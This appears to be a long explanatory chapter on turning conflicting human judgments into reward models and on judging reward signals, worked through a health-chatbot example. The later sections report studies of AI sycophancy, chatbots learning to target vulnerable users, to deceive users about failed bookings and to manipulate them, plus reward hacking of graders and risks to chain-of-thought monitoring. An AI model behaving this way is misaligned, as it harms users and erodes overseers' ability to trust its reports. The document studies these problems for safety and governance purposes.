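Suppose the health chatbot's developer recruits the new pool, and the eight health professionals who speak A disagree on 40 pairs of answers about children's fevers. The assessor has them judge the pairs again two weeks later. On nine pairs, some professionals reverse their choices, so the disagreement disappears or changes sides. The assessor learns from interviews that some professionals imagined a family living near a hospital and others a family two hours away. Once the instructions specify the distance, they agree on another 19 pairs. On the remaining 12, they still disagree about how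 many unnecessary trips to hospital are acceptable to avoid missing one serious illness. The assessor marks these 12 as real disagreements and asks the developer how the reward model will treat them.

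## Combining conflicting judgments into one reward

The health chatbot's developer plans to train a single reward model on everyone's choices, including those on the 12 disputed pairs. This amounts to a voting rule, and different voting rules can produce different winners from the same votes.

Suppose a parent asks about a child's fever. Answer A is to wait at home and watch for warning signs, B is to phone a nurse, and C is to go to hospital now. Of the raters, 60% rank the answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival by 60 to 40, so majority voting picks A. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the average win rates are:

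- A: (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6
- B: (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7
- C: (0.4 + 0.0) / 2 = 0.2

A reward model trained on the pooled choices with the Bradley-Terry formula gives B the highest score, although most raters prefer A.

### The Borda count

In the Borda count, a voting method, each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. With 100 raters, A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40, the same order as their average win rates. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a pooled Bradley-Terry reward always ranks answers in this order. Training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of beating each rival, so the order of the scores must match the order of the win rates.

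In the fever example, the best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C.

| Pair | Raters who prefer the first answer | Share predicted from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

No three scores can reproduce all the votes, and the best compromise gets the winner between A and B wrong.

The proof assumes that data are unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often and that the reward model can give any answer any score. If raters compared A with B more than twice as often as they compared the other pairs, A would come first. A would also come first if the developer added a near-copy of A that everyone ranked just below it, because A would then have an answer it easily beats, as B already has in C. The developer's choice of which answers to compare, and how often, can therefore determine which answer wins,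 even if no rater changes their mind. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites a way to reweight the Bradley-Terry training penalty so that it resists such copies.

Siththaranjan's team uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' choices but is not given to the reward model, such as a rater's income. In their hypothetical example, a chatbot advises students applying to college, and most of its users come from wealthy families. These users would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This helps the majority slightly but badly hurts the students who need the money. Pooling raters' judgments can therefore neglect a minority, as it does here, or override a majority, as in the fever example.

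### Why neither winner is simply a mistake

The raters' rankings don't show how strongly they feel. Here are two sets of values, from 0 to 10, that would produce the same votes about the fever.

| | A: wait | B: phone a nurse | C: hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, the 60% | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Case 1, the 40% | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Case 1, average | 6.0 | 9.4 | 2.0 |
| Case 2, the 60% | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Case 2, the 40% | 8 | 10 | 9 |
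| Case 2, average | 9.2 | 4.6 | 3.6 |

In case 1, the majority would hardly mind phoning a nurse, while the minority thinks waiting is dangerous, so B is better on average. In case 2, A is better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank answers correctly by their average from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The pooled reward ranks them correctly when hidden differences act like random noise of the same kind for every answer. Careless clicking roughly fits that condition, but disagreement about when a child needs a hospital does not.

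Someone who knew the values could still reasonably choose A in case 1, reasoning that each rater should have an equal say and most prefer A. The choice between A and B therefore depends partly on facts about the raters and partly on whether the developer should follow the majority or seek the highest average benefit. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences contains a collective decision rule, whether or not its designers meant to choose one.

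### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule avoids all such problems. His theorem concerns rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- Unanimity: if everyone ranks B above C, so does the collective ranking.
- Independence: the collective order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.
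- No dictator: there is no one person whose ranking always prevails.

A pooled reward model that can give any answer any score meets the conditions on unanimity and dictators but violates independence. Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40. Including C changes the winner, even though no rater ranks C first.

The theorem applies to a single reward model because its scores put all the answers in one order. But a developer may not need a rule that works for every possible set of rankings. The fever answers run from the least to the most cautious, and each rater likes an answer less the further it is from their favourite. When opinions fit a single scale like this, majority voting gives a consistent order, here A, B, C. Opinions on religion or politics may not fit a single scale, and majorities can then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

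Arrow's theorem also assumes that the rule uses only rankings and produces one order for everybody. A developer can avoid the theorem's result by asking raters how much they mind each answer, or by giving different people different answers. However, raters may exaggerate how much they mind.

The Borda count also lets raters gain by lying about their rankings. In the fever example, if just over a third of the majority pretended to prefer the hospital to the nurse, B's average win rate would fall below 0.6 and A would win. Contract workers have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users might.

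### When a reward model overrules everyone

A more constrained reward model can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the other. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied linear reward models, which score each answer by multiplying each of a fixed list of features by a weight and adding up the results. They tested two requirements. Pareto optimality requires the model to rank one answer above another if every rater does. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, if such a ranking exists and the model can produce it.

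Ge and colleagues proved that training with the Bradley-Terry penalty, or any of a broad family of similar penalties, can violate both requirements. Their counterexample has three answers and a near-copy of each. Every rater prefers one near-copy to its original, but the trained model ranks the original higher. This can happen because changing one weight moves the scores of all the answers, so the best overall fit may reverse a small difference that everyone agrees on if doing so reduces larger errors elsewhere. The result holds even when raters give complete rankings and every pair counts equally.

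The team also designed a rule that meets both requirements. It keeps every unanimous preference and fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the answers the features allow there and chooses the one that wins the most majority contests. The team presents the rule as theory and doesn't claim it would improve a chatbot. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports a practical algorithm, also for linear rewards, that violated the two requirements less often than Bradley-Terry training did on both synthetic and real data.

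Real reward models usually learn their features as well as the weights, so they are more flexible than the models the theorem covers. An assessor can check for the problem with little effort by taking pairs on which all the raters agreed and counting how often the reward model ranks them the opposite way.

### How far the result can fall short of the best average

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average benefit users can lose. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the trained model's average benefit. They assume that each person values every answer between 0 and 1, that the developer has unlimited comparisons, and that each person's choices follow their own Bradley-Terry formula, which makes choices more consistent when preferences are stronger. A number, called *s* here, sets how consistent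 the choices are. When *s* is 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99.3% of the time.

Some loss is unavoidable under these assumptions. Suppose a fifth of the health chatbot's users have no car. They value an answer that mentions free transport to hospital at 1 and every other answer at 0. Everyone else values the transport answer at 0 and the others at 0.1. With *s* at 5, the people without cars almost always choose the transport answer, and the others choose it 38% of the time, so it gets about half the votes against any rival. Its average benefit is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the others. But if each user judges only one pair, nothing in the votes distinguishes it. With many answers to choose from, no method can guarantee a distortion below

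(s / 2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

which is about 2.5 when *s* is 5.

If RLHF doesn't limit how far the chatbot moves from the original model, the distortion is at most the square of that figure, about 6.4. With such a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially as *s* rises. In the proof, most comparisons involve an answer that the original model almost never gives. The reward model fits that answer well but puts two others, the only ones the chatbot can realistically give, in the wrong order. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF can perform this badly when the compared answers come from the original model in their usual proportions. An assessor should therefore ask where the compared answers came from.

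An alternative, Nash learning, looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in a vote. It achieves the lowest possible distortion in every setting the team studied. For the fever question, it would always choose A, which is the worse choice on average in case 1. Its guarantee limits how large the loss can be but doesn't ensure the best answer each time.

### Keeping more than one reward

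A developer can also preserve the disagreement by training several reward models. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) call such a set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of reward models that score one answer higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. For the fever question, one model with a weight of 0.6 that ranks the answers A, B, C and another with a weight of 0.4 that ranks them B, C, A would be perfectly calibrated. A single model that matched the majority on every pair would have an average squared error of 0.107.

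The team proved that a small set of models can come close to perfect calibration without including any with extreme views. They then trained up to eight reward models on each of four datasets, with each new model correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. On prompts held back from training, sets of two to four models had a lower error than any single model could achieve by giving one fixed verdict per pair. The improvement levelled off at around six models. The models also ranked new answers differently from each other.

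This method requires several judgments of each pair but no information about who the raters are, so the developer can't identify the groups behind the disagreement. Every pair splits evenly if half the raters rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A, and also if half rank B, A, C and half rank C, A, B. The two populations produce identical pairwise votes, even though the natural compromise is B in the first and A in the second.

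The team measured how well the reward models matched raters, but did not test whether people were happier with the resulting chatbots. Developers still have to decide how to use the models. They could, for instance, show several answers, let users choose a perspective or pick a model at random. Random selection would be indefensible for the fever question, because two parents with equally sick children could get different advice by chance. Halpern and colleagues warn that pairwise calibration may not suit highly contested or sensitive topics.

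Another approach is to protect the worst-off group. MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, learns reward models for different groups and trains the chatbot to raise the average reward of the group whose average is lowest. If the developer knew the values in the fever example, this rule would choose B in case 1, where nobody's value falls below 9, and A in case 2. But Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so adding 10 to all of one group's scores could change which group appears worst off without changing any predicted choice. The developer therefore has to decide how to compare groups before applying the rule, and the rule can't protect a group that nobody has identified.

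Personal rewards adapt the chatbot to each user, which avoids the need for groups. Halpern and colleagues note that these methods sometimes need strong assumptions to be feasible, and that personalisation may create echo chambers. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues argued in 2023 for "personalisation within bounds". A user of the health chatbot could reasonably choose short answers or a formal tone, but the maximum dose of a painkiller should stay the same even for a user who dislikes being told about it. A highly personalised chatbot still needs default settings for new users, so some collective choice remains.

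### Asking the public to choose principles

People can vote on the rules for judging answers instead of on the answers themselves. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after the researchers removed duplicate, irrelevant and offensive ones.

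The researchers used the votes to sort participants into two opinion groups. They then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. A statement with 95% support in one group and 60% in the other scores 0.57, while one with 80% in both scores 0.64. The cutoff was 0.723, which a statement reaches with about 85% support in both groups. The researchers chose this cutoff to get 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's own list of principles.

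They trained two models that differed only in which list an AI judge applied during training. The lists shared about half their ideas, but the public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and performed about as well as the other model in mathematics and language understanding. Raters found no significant difference in helpfulness, though the model trained on the public's list scored lower on harmlessness by a barely significant margin. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, that model explained the evidence, while the other refused to answer.

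*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring formula partly answers this objection by letting a small opinion group block a statement that a large one supports. But a small group can't add a rule that it badly needs if others don't care about it. The researchers also left the model to decide what to do when principles conflicted, and had no direct measure of how closely it followed them. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any specific principle.

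OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a different process, which the company tried in 2025. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. They had to be able to read English but could write in their own language. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour.

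People agreed with that model about 80% of the time. This is weaker evidence that people support the rules than it seems, because the model had already learned from human preference data and may have relied on those preferences where the rules were vague. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI clarified its rules on political content, declined to allow tailored political content and deferred a change on erotica. The reviewers also considered risks that participants had not weighed, such as mass political manipulation. Such risks are a good reason not to adopt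 every popular proposal, but OpenAI still made the decisions, using participants' judgments as evidence. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

### Whether preferences are the right basis

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), object to treating preferences as the target at all. A choice between two answers leaves out the reasons for it, and people may hold values that no single scale can compare. Preferences can also be unjust, and a theory of how to satisfy them gives no grounds for excluding any. They propose instead that AI systems should meet standards suited to their social role, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. A good nurse, for example, uses professional standards to determine the safe dose of a medicine instead of letting patients vote on it.

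A defender of preferences can reply that people disagree about standards too. Someone has to decide who negotiates and what happens when they can't agree, which brings back the problems of voting. Huang and colleagues draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues for principles that people widely regard as fair and that come from a fair process. People may accept the result of such a process even if they would have chosen differently. Raters' choices are still useful evidence for applying a standard. For example, if the standard is that parents must understand the advice, developers still need to ask parents whether they do.

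The objection is convincing for medical safety, where a popular answer can be wrong, but much less so for tone or length, where people's preferences are most of what matters. The reply shows that developers who use role-based standards still need a decision rule, but it doesn't show that they should treat every recorded preference as a vote.

### A rule for the health chatbot

If the developer trained one reward model on the choices of all 600 adults in the assessor's proposed pool, speakers of C would have a third of the influence, although they are 5% of adults. Suppose 40% of the raters who speak A, 60% of those who speak B and 80% of those who speak C prefer shorter answers. Shorter answers would win with 60% of the pooled votes, but would lose with 45% if the votes were weighted to match the population. The assessor recommends avoiding the choice between these weightings by training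 a separate reward for clarity and respect in each language, because speakers of A and C never have to share an answer.

Medical advice should not vary by language, so the 12 disputed pairs need a common rule. The assessor asks the developer to have the health professionals rate how harmful each answer would be, as well as choose between them. If most of those who prefer waiting at home would also accept a call to a nurse, she will support B. The developer must publish how the votes split and the reason for the choice, so doctors who disagree can challenge it.

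## Deciding which rewards and training objectives are permissible

The health chatbot's developer could recruit the new pool of raters, treat them well, combine their judgments by a published rule, and still train a harmful chatbot. Reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to increase whatever the reward measures, and it can often do that without helping the user.

The developer now proposes three additions to the reward: whether a user clicks thumbs-up, how long the session lasts, and how accurate clinicians judge the answers to be. The assessor checks whether each addition could train the model to please users instead of telling them the truth, influence them, encourage longer use or dependence, or satisfy a checker without giving better answers.

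### When agreement earns more than accuracy

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of the truth or their interests. Users can cause it while giving entirely honest feedback. Suppose someone with chest pain writes that it must be indigestion. One reply urges them to get medical help now, and another agrees that it's probably indigestion. The developer's model predicts a 20% chance of a thumbs-up for the warning and 90% for the agreement. If thumbs-up has a weight of 0.2 in the reward, agreeing gains

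0.2 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.14

The rest of the reward has to favour the warning by more than 0.14 to outweigh this. It probably does for chest pain, where any competent rater would see the danger. It may not when the user praises a useless but harmless supplement, because raters may see little difference between the replies. A small weight therefore protects the user only when the other signals strongly favour the warning.

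In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with fresher data and changes to the chatbot's memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's account was an early assessment and includes no experiment that separates the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes.

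OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday. Its tests before the launch had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in a live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to rely on the users' response. The trial measured that response partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of signal OpenAI had just added to the reward. A model trained to earn clicks will tend to do well in a trial that counts clicks, so the result was weak evidence that the reward was sound.

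OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when it could not measure the behaviour exactly. It still considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks including thumbs-up data at all is risky, since nobody understands all the ways it can fail. A developer can respect both views by using thumbs-down clicks to find faulty answers and leaving thumbs-up clicks out of the reward.

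Later measurements suggest that developers can reduce sycophancy but have not removed it. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes scoring replies for sycophancy and using that score as a reward signal. The company reported that, on prompts designed to provoke sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. This is encouraging, though a company's own test is weaker evidence when training has rewarded a similar score. In October 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did.

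Cheng's team also ran experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated its replies as better and were more willing to use it again, even though it had served them worse. The experiments were about personal conflicts, so they can't show how flattery affects medical decisions.

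### Rewards for influencing the user

Flattery mostly adapts the answer to the user, but a chatbot can also earn approval by changing what the user believes or does, or by hiding facts that would lower the rating. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this would happen when chatbots were trained on simulated users' approval. The starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already gone through safety training and behaved well in nearly all the study's settings.

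The experiment had four settings. An AI model wrote about 128,000 opening situations, and other models played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the team trained the chatbot on the conversations rated especially good or bad, then let the new version talk to more users.

| Setting | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as to use drugs | To encourage the wish |
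| Booking with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the error | To claim success or discourage the booking |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A user who tried it and had a good time | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. At first, every simulated user gave this exploitable feedback, which is unrealistic for therapy, where many people value hard truths. The team therefore made only some of the therapy users vulnerable and described the rest as independent. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them. It still learned to do this when their descriptions did not call them gullible.

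Some invented figures show why the reward favours this. Independent users approve of honest advice 90% of the time and of flattery 40% of the time. Vulnerable users approve of honest advice 30% of the time and of flattery 90%. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the average approval rates are:

- Honest advice for everyone: 0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.888
- Flattery for everyone: 0.98 × 0.40 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.410
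- Flattery for vulnerable users only: 0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.900

Targeting vulnerable users earns the highest reward, so training favors it whenever the conversation reveals which users are vulnerable. The reward is only 0.012 higher than for complete honesty, so a developer who watched the average would see nothing wrong.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training examples had little effect, even when these made up as much as 75% of the training data. Having a second AI model remove harmful conversations before each round often helped. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by raising doubts about the weather. This manipulation is harder to detect than the false claims, which users would eventually have discovered.

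Public tests often failed to detect the damage. Chatbots trained on exploitable feedback mostly scored about the same as the original models on tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ. Extra safety training improved the scores but did not stop the harmful advice in therapy. An assessor should read conversations with the product's own users, including those who seem dependent on it, rather than rely on a general test.

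No real people took part in these experiments, and the researchers chose settings in which they expected problems. They found the same pattern in larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, but all of these models are now old. The results show what a reward can teach a model, but they don't measure how often commercial products have learned it. The GPT-4o update made a real product too agreeable, but OpenAI's account contains no evidence that the model singled out vulnerable users.

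A reward can also change the preferences it measures. For example, a user might value plain warnings at 6 and reassurance at 4, on a scale from 0 to 10. After a year of reassurance from the chatbot, the user values warnings at 3 and reassurance at 9. A reward based on final satisfaction favours the chatbot that changed the user, even though the user originally valued reassurance at only 4, because reassurance now scores 9 and warnings would have scored 6 if the user's preferences had stayed the same.

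Scoring everything by the user's original values would stop this, but it would also penalise a chatbot for teaching a frightened person to appreciate plain information. In 2024 Micah Carroll and other researchers compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and each one either permitted undesirable influence or made the system too cautious. An assessor can't prohibit every reward that encourages a chatbot to change what people want, because that would rule out helping a smoker to quit. She can ask whether the reward scores the chatbot higher for changes that the user would reject if they saw how those changes came about.

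### Rewards for time and dependence

A parent whose child has swallowed bleach needs one clear instruction and should then leave the chat. A vague reply could lead to ten more questions and a session many times longer, so it would earn a higher reward if session length were counted. A thumbs-up at least records the user's opinion, but a user in a long session may be enjoying the conversation, struggling to get an answer or too anxious to stop.

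Developers can raise engagement this way. In a 2023 experiment cited by Williams and colleagues, Robert Irvine and colleagues tested a commercial app for chatting with invented characters. They trained a reward model on users' behaviour, such as whether they kept talking, and used it to choose among several candidate replies. The team reported conversations up to 70% longer and more than 30% better retention of users. They did not use the reward model to retrain the chatbot, so a developer who says that engagement is "not a training objective" may still be using it to decide what people read.

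The evidence that longer use harms people is less clear. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks in a trial published in 2025. Those who used ChatGPT more each day tended to report more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but participants chose how long to chat. Lonely people may therefore have used the chatbot more, rather than becoming lonelier because of it.

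That uncertainty is a reason to be cautious about claiming harm, but the assessor can reject the reward without proof of harm. When people seek health information, session length has no dependable relation to what they came for. A developer of an exercise programme for back pain could make a better case for rewarding session length, because patients benefit from practising regularly. Even then, rewarding completed exercises would be better than rewarding minutes, since a user can spend minutes searching for the right exercise.

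### Satisfying the checker

Reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not want, can happen with any checker, human or automatic. In a 2024 experiment by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, people with limited time judged models' answers to reading questions and programming problems. After RLHF, the answers persuaded more people but were not correct more often. The rate at which people accepted incorrect answers rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

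Training makes easily spotted wrong answers less likely, but it also favours wrong answers that even careful, unbiased raters can't spot in the time they have. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to exploit than users in one respect, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can therefore learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

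The same problem arises with a model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many recent models write out before they answer. These steps can help people find misconduct. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that mentions its intention to cheat, which makes it easier to monitor than a model that cheats without mentioning it. But if a grader scores the steps during training, the model may learn to produce reasoning that looks acceptable while its behaviour stays the same, which would make the developers' monitoring less useful.

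For this reason, OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 advise developers not to let automated graders see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The company had already broken this rule by accident while training some released models. OpenAI reported no clear loss in how well people could monitor those models' reasoning, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The research organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI kept the rule because it still expects that enough pressure of this kind would do damage.

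The rule has a drawback, because a grader who sees only the answer may reward a correct diagnosis that rests on bad reasoning. It also doesn't make the written reasoning honest. Williams and colleagues did not reward their models' reasoning, but when they asked a model trained on user approval to reason before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. A chain of thought is therefore useful when it reveals a problem, but a reassuring one is only weak evidence that there is no problem.

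### What the law prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some practices and has applied since February 2025. One ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. Another covers the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Both apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

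The bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act apply when distorting behaviour is "the objective, or the effect" of what the system does, so a company can break the law without having chosen a manipulative training objective. A company might argue that the word "purposefully" excludes techniques nobody intended, but the European Commission recognises in its 2025 guidelines that a system may learn manipulation by gaming human feedback. Article 5 covers selling, supplying and using AI systems, but does not prohibit rewards themselves. A developer could therefore reward a chatbot for longer sessions and break no rule until someone marketed or used the result.

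In practice, Article 5 mainly governs outcomes, and only serious ones. A chatbot that wastes people's evenings would probably not cause enough harm to be prohibited. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities might also not cover the people whom the simulated therapist learned to target, because its list of vulnerabilities does not include gullibility or dependence on a chatbot. The ban on manipulation could still protect them.

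China's rules come closer to governing design. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued interim measures on "anthropomorphic" AI services. The measures took effect on 15 July 2026. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, they add specific duties on emotional dependency, addiction and the protection of minors to existing AI rules.

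The draft, released in December 2025, would have banned designs intended to replace real-world social interaction, manipulate users' psychology or encourage addiction and emotional reliance, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*. A ban on a design's purpose would apply to the reward more directly than Article 5 does. A company that trained a companion chatbot to maximise session length would struggle to argue that it hadn't intended to keep people using it. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* classifies Article 10 of the final measures as a design requirement. The draft has no legal force, so developers should take the exact prohibition from Article 10.

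It also matters which chatbots the measures cover. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, noted that the draft defined the products it covers as those that think and communicate like humans and "engage in emotional interaction", which could mean only AI companions or nearly every chatbot. A health chatbot that comforts a worried parent might or might not be covered.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a published procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. When they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least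 $1,000 per violation.

An earlier version of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving users unpredictable rewards or encouraging them to use the chatbot more. Legislators removed that provision before passing the bill. The final law governs parts of the product's design, such as notices and reminders, but not the training objective. A company can comply by showing a teenager a reminder every three hours and still train the chatbot to be as compelling as possible.

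### Developers' own rules

Developers' published rules go further than these laws but mostly describe how a model should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to avoid sycophancy and says that the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how a user phrases the question. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution says that Claude models should not flatter users or try to increase their engagement or reliance. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn programming. As a test for manipulation, it says that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing.

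Rules like these can affect training. Anthropic uses its constitution to produce and judge training examples, and OpenAI considers agreement with the Model Spec when choosing rewards. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, but nobody had turned that rule into a test that could stop the launch, and the new reward worked against the rule. In its account of the failure, OpenAI accepted that stated goals need strong evaluations to back them up. An assessor should therefore ask for the test and its result as well as the rule.

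OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to provide structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was published in September 2026, after the company's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other industries with serious safety risks have long used safety cases.

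A Reward Report records why the designers chose a reward, whereas in a safety case the developer has to argue that the result is safe. The main claim might be that adding the thumbs-up signal with a weight of 0.2 won't make the health chatbot's advice less accurate for any group of users. The developer would divide this into smaller claims, such as that users who hold a mistaken belief get the same medical facts as other users, and provide test results for each. It would also have to state its assumptions, for example that the test users resemble the real ones. A reviewer can then challenge a particular claim or assumption, which is difficult when a developer offers only a table of good scores.

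OpenAI's guidelines include several rules that would directly govern what training rewards. According to The Indian Express, developers should avoid reinforcing reward hacks, have people and AI agents check the training data, and adjust graders to penalise models that exploit their test environments. They should also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds for stopping. But the guidelines cover only the reinforcement learning stage, and they respond mainly to agents that break into computer systems. A chatbot that flatters patients could go unnoticed under most of these rules.

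OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. On 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced them and now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, with a safety review before each new stage. A company that writes its own safety case and decides whether to accept it has a conflict of interest, so outside review matters.

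OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors that same month. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months and will test, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. It plans to publish a report on training incentives. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they will have less access than employees, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised them equal access. The assessors also can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently.

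### Judging the three proposed signals

None of these rules determines whether the health chatbot's developer may use its three signals, so the assessor checks each signal for the four faults.

| Signal | Pleasing over truth | Influence over the user | Time or dependence | Satisfying the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | Fails: agreement earns clicks | Fails: the chatbot can learn whom to flatter | Doubtful: attached users may click more | Fails: most users can't check medical facts |
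| Session length | Fails: a vague answer can last longer | Fails: causing worry prolongs a session | Fails: it directly rewards time | Fails: splitting an answer into parts adds minutes |
| Clinician-graded accuracy | Mostly passes | Mostly passes: the clinician is not the user | Passes | Fails: a plausible error can earn a high grade |

Clinicians' grades are the most promising because their one serious fault, accepting some wrong answers, can be measured. Before training, the assessor has clinicians grade answers at their normal speed, then has specialists check the same answers with reference books and no time limit. The clinicians accept 10 of 100 answers that the specialists find wrong. After training, she repeats the exercise, and the clinicians accept 25 of 100 new wrong answers. The increase is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10, so the chatbot has probably become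 better at making errors look convincing. The developer should stop using those grades until clinicians have more time or better sources.

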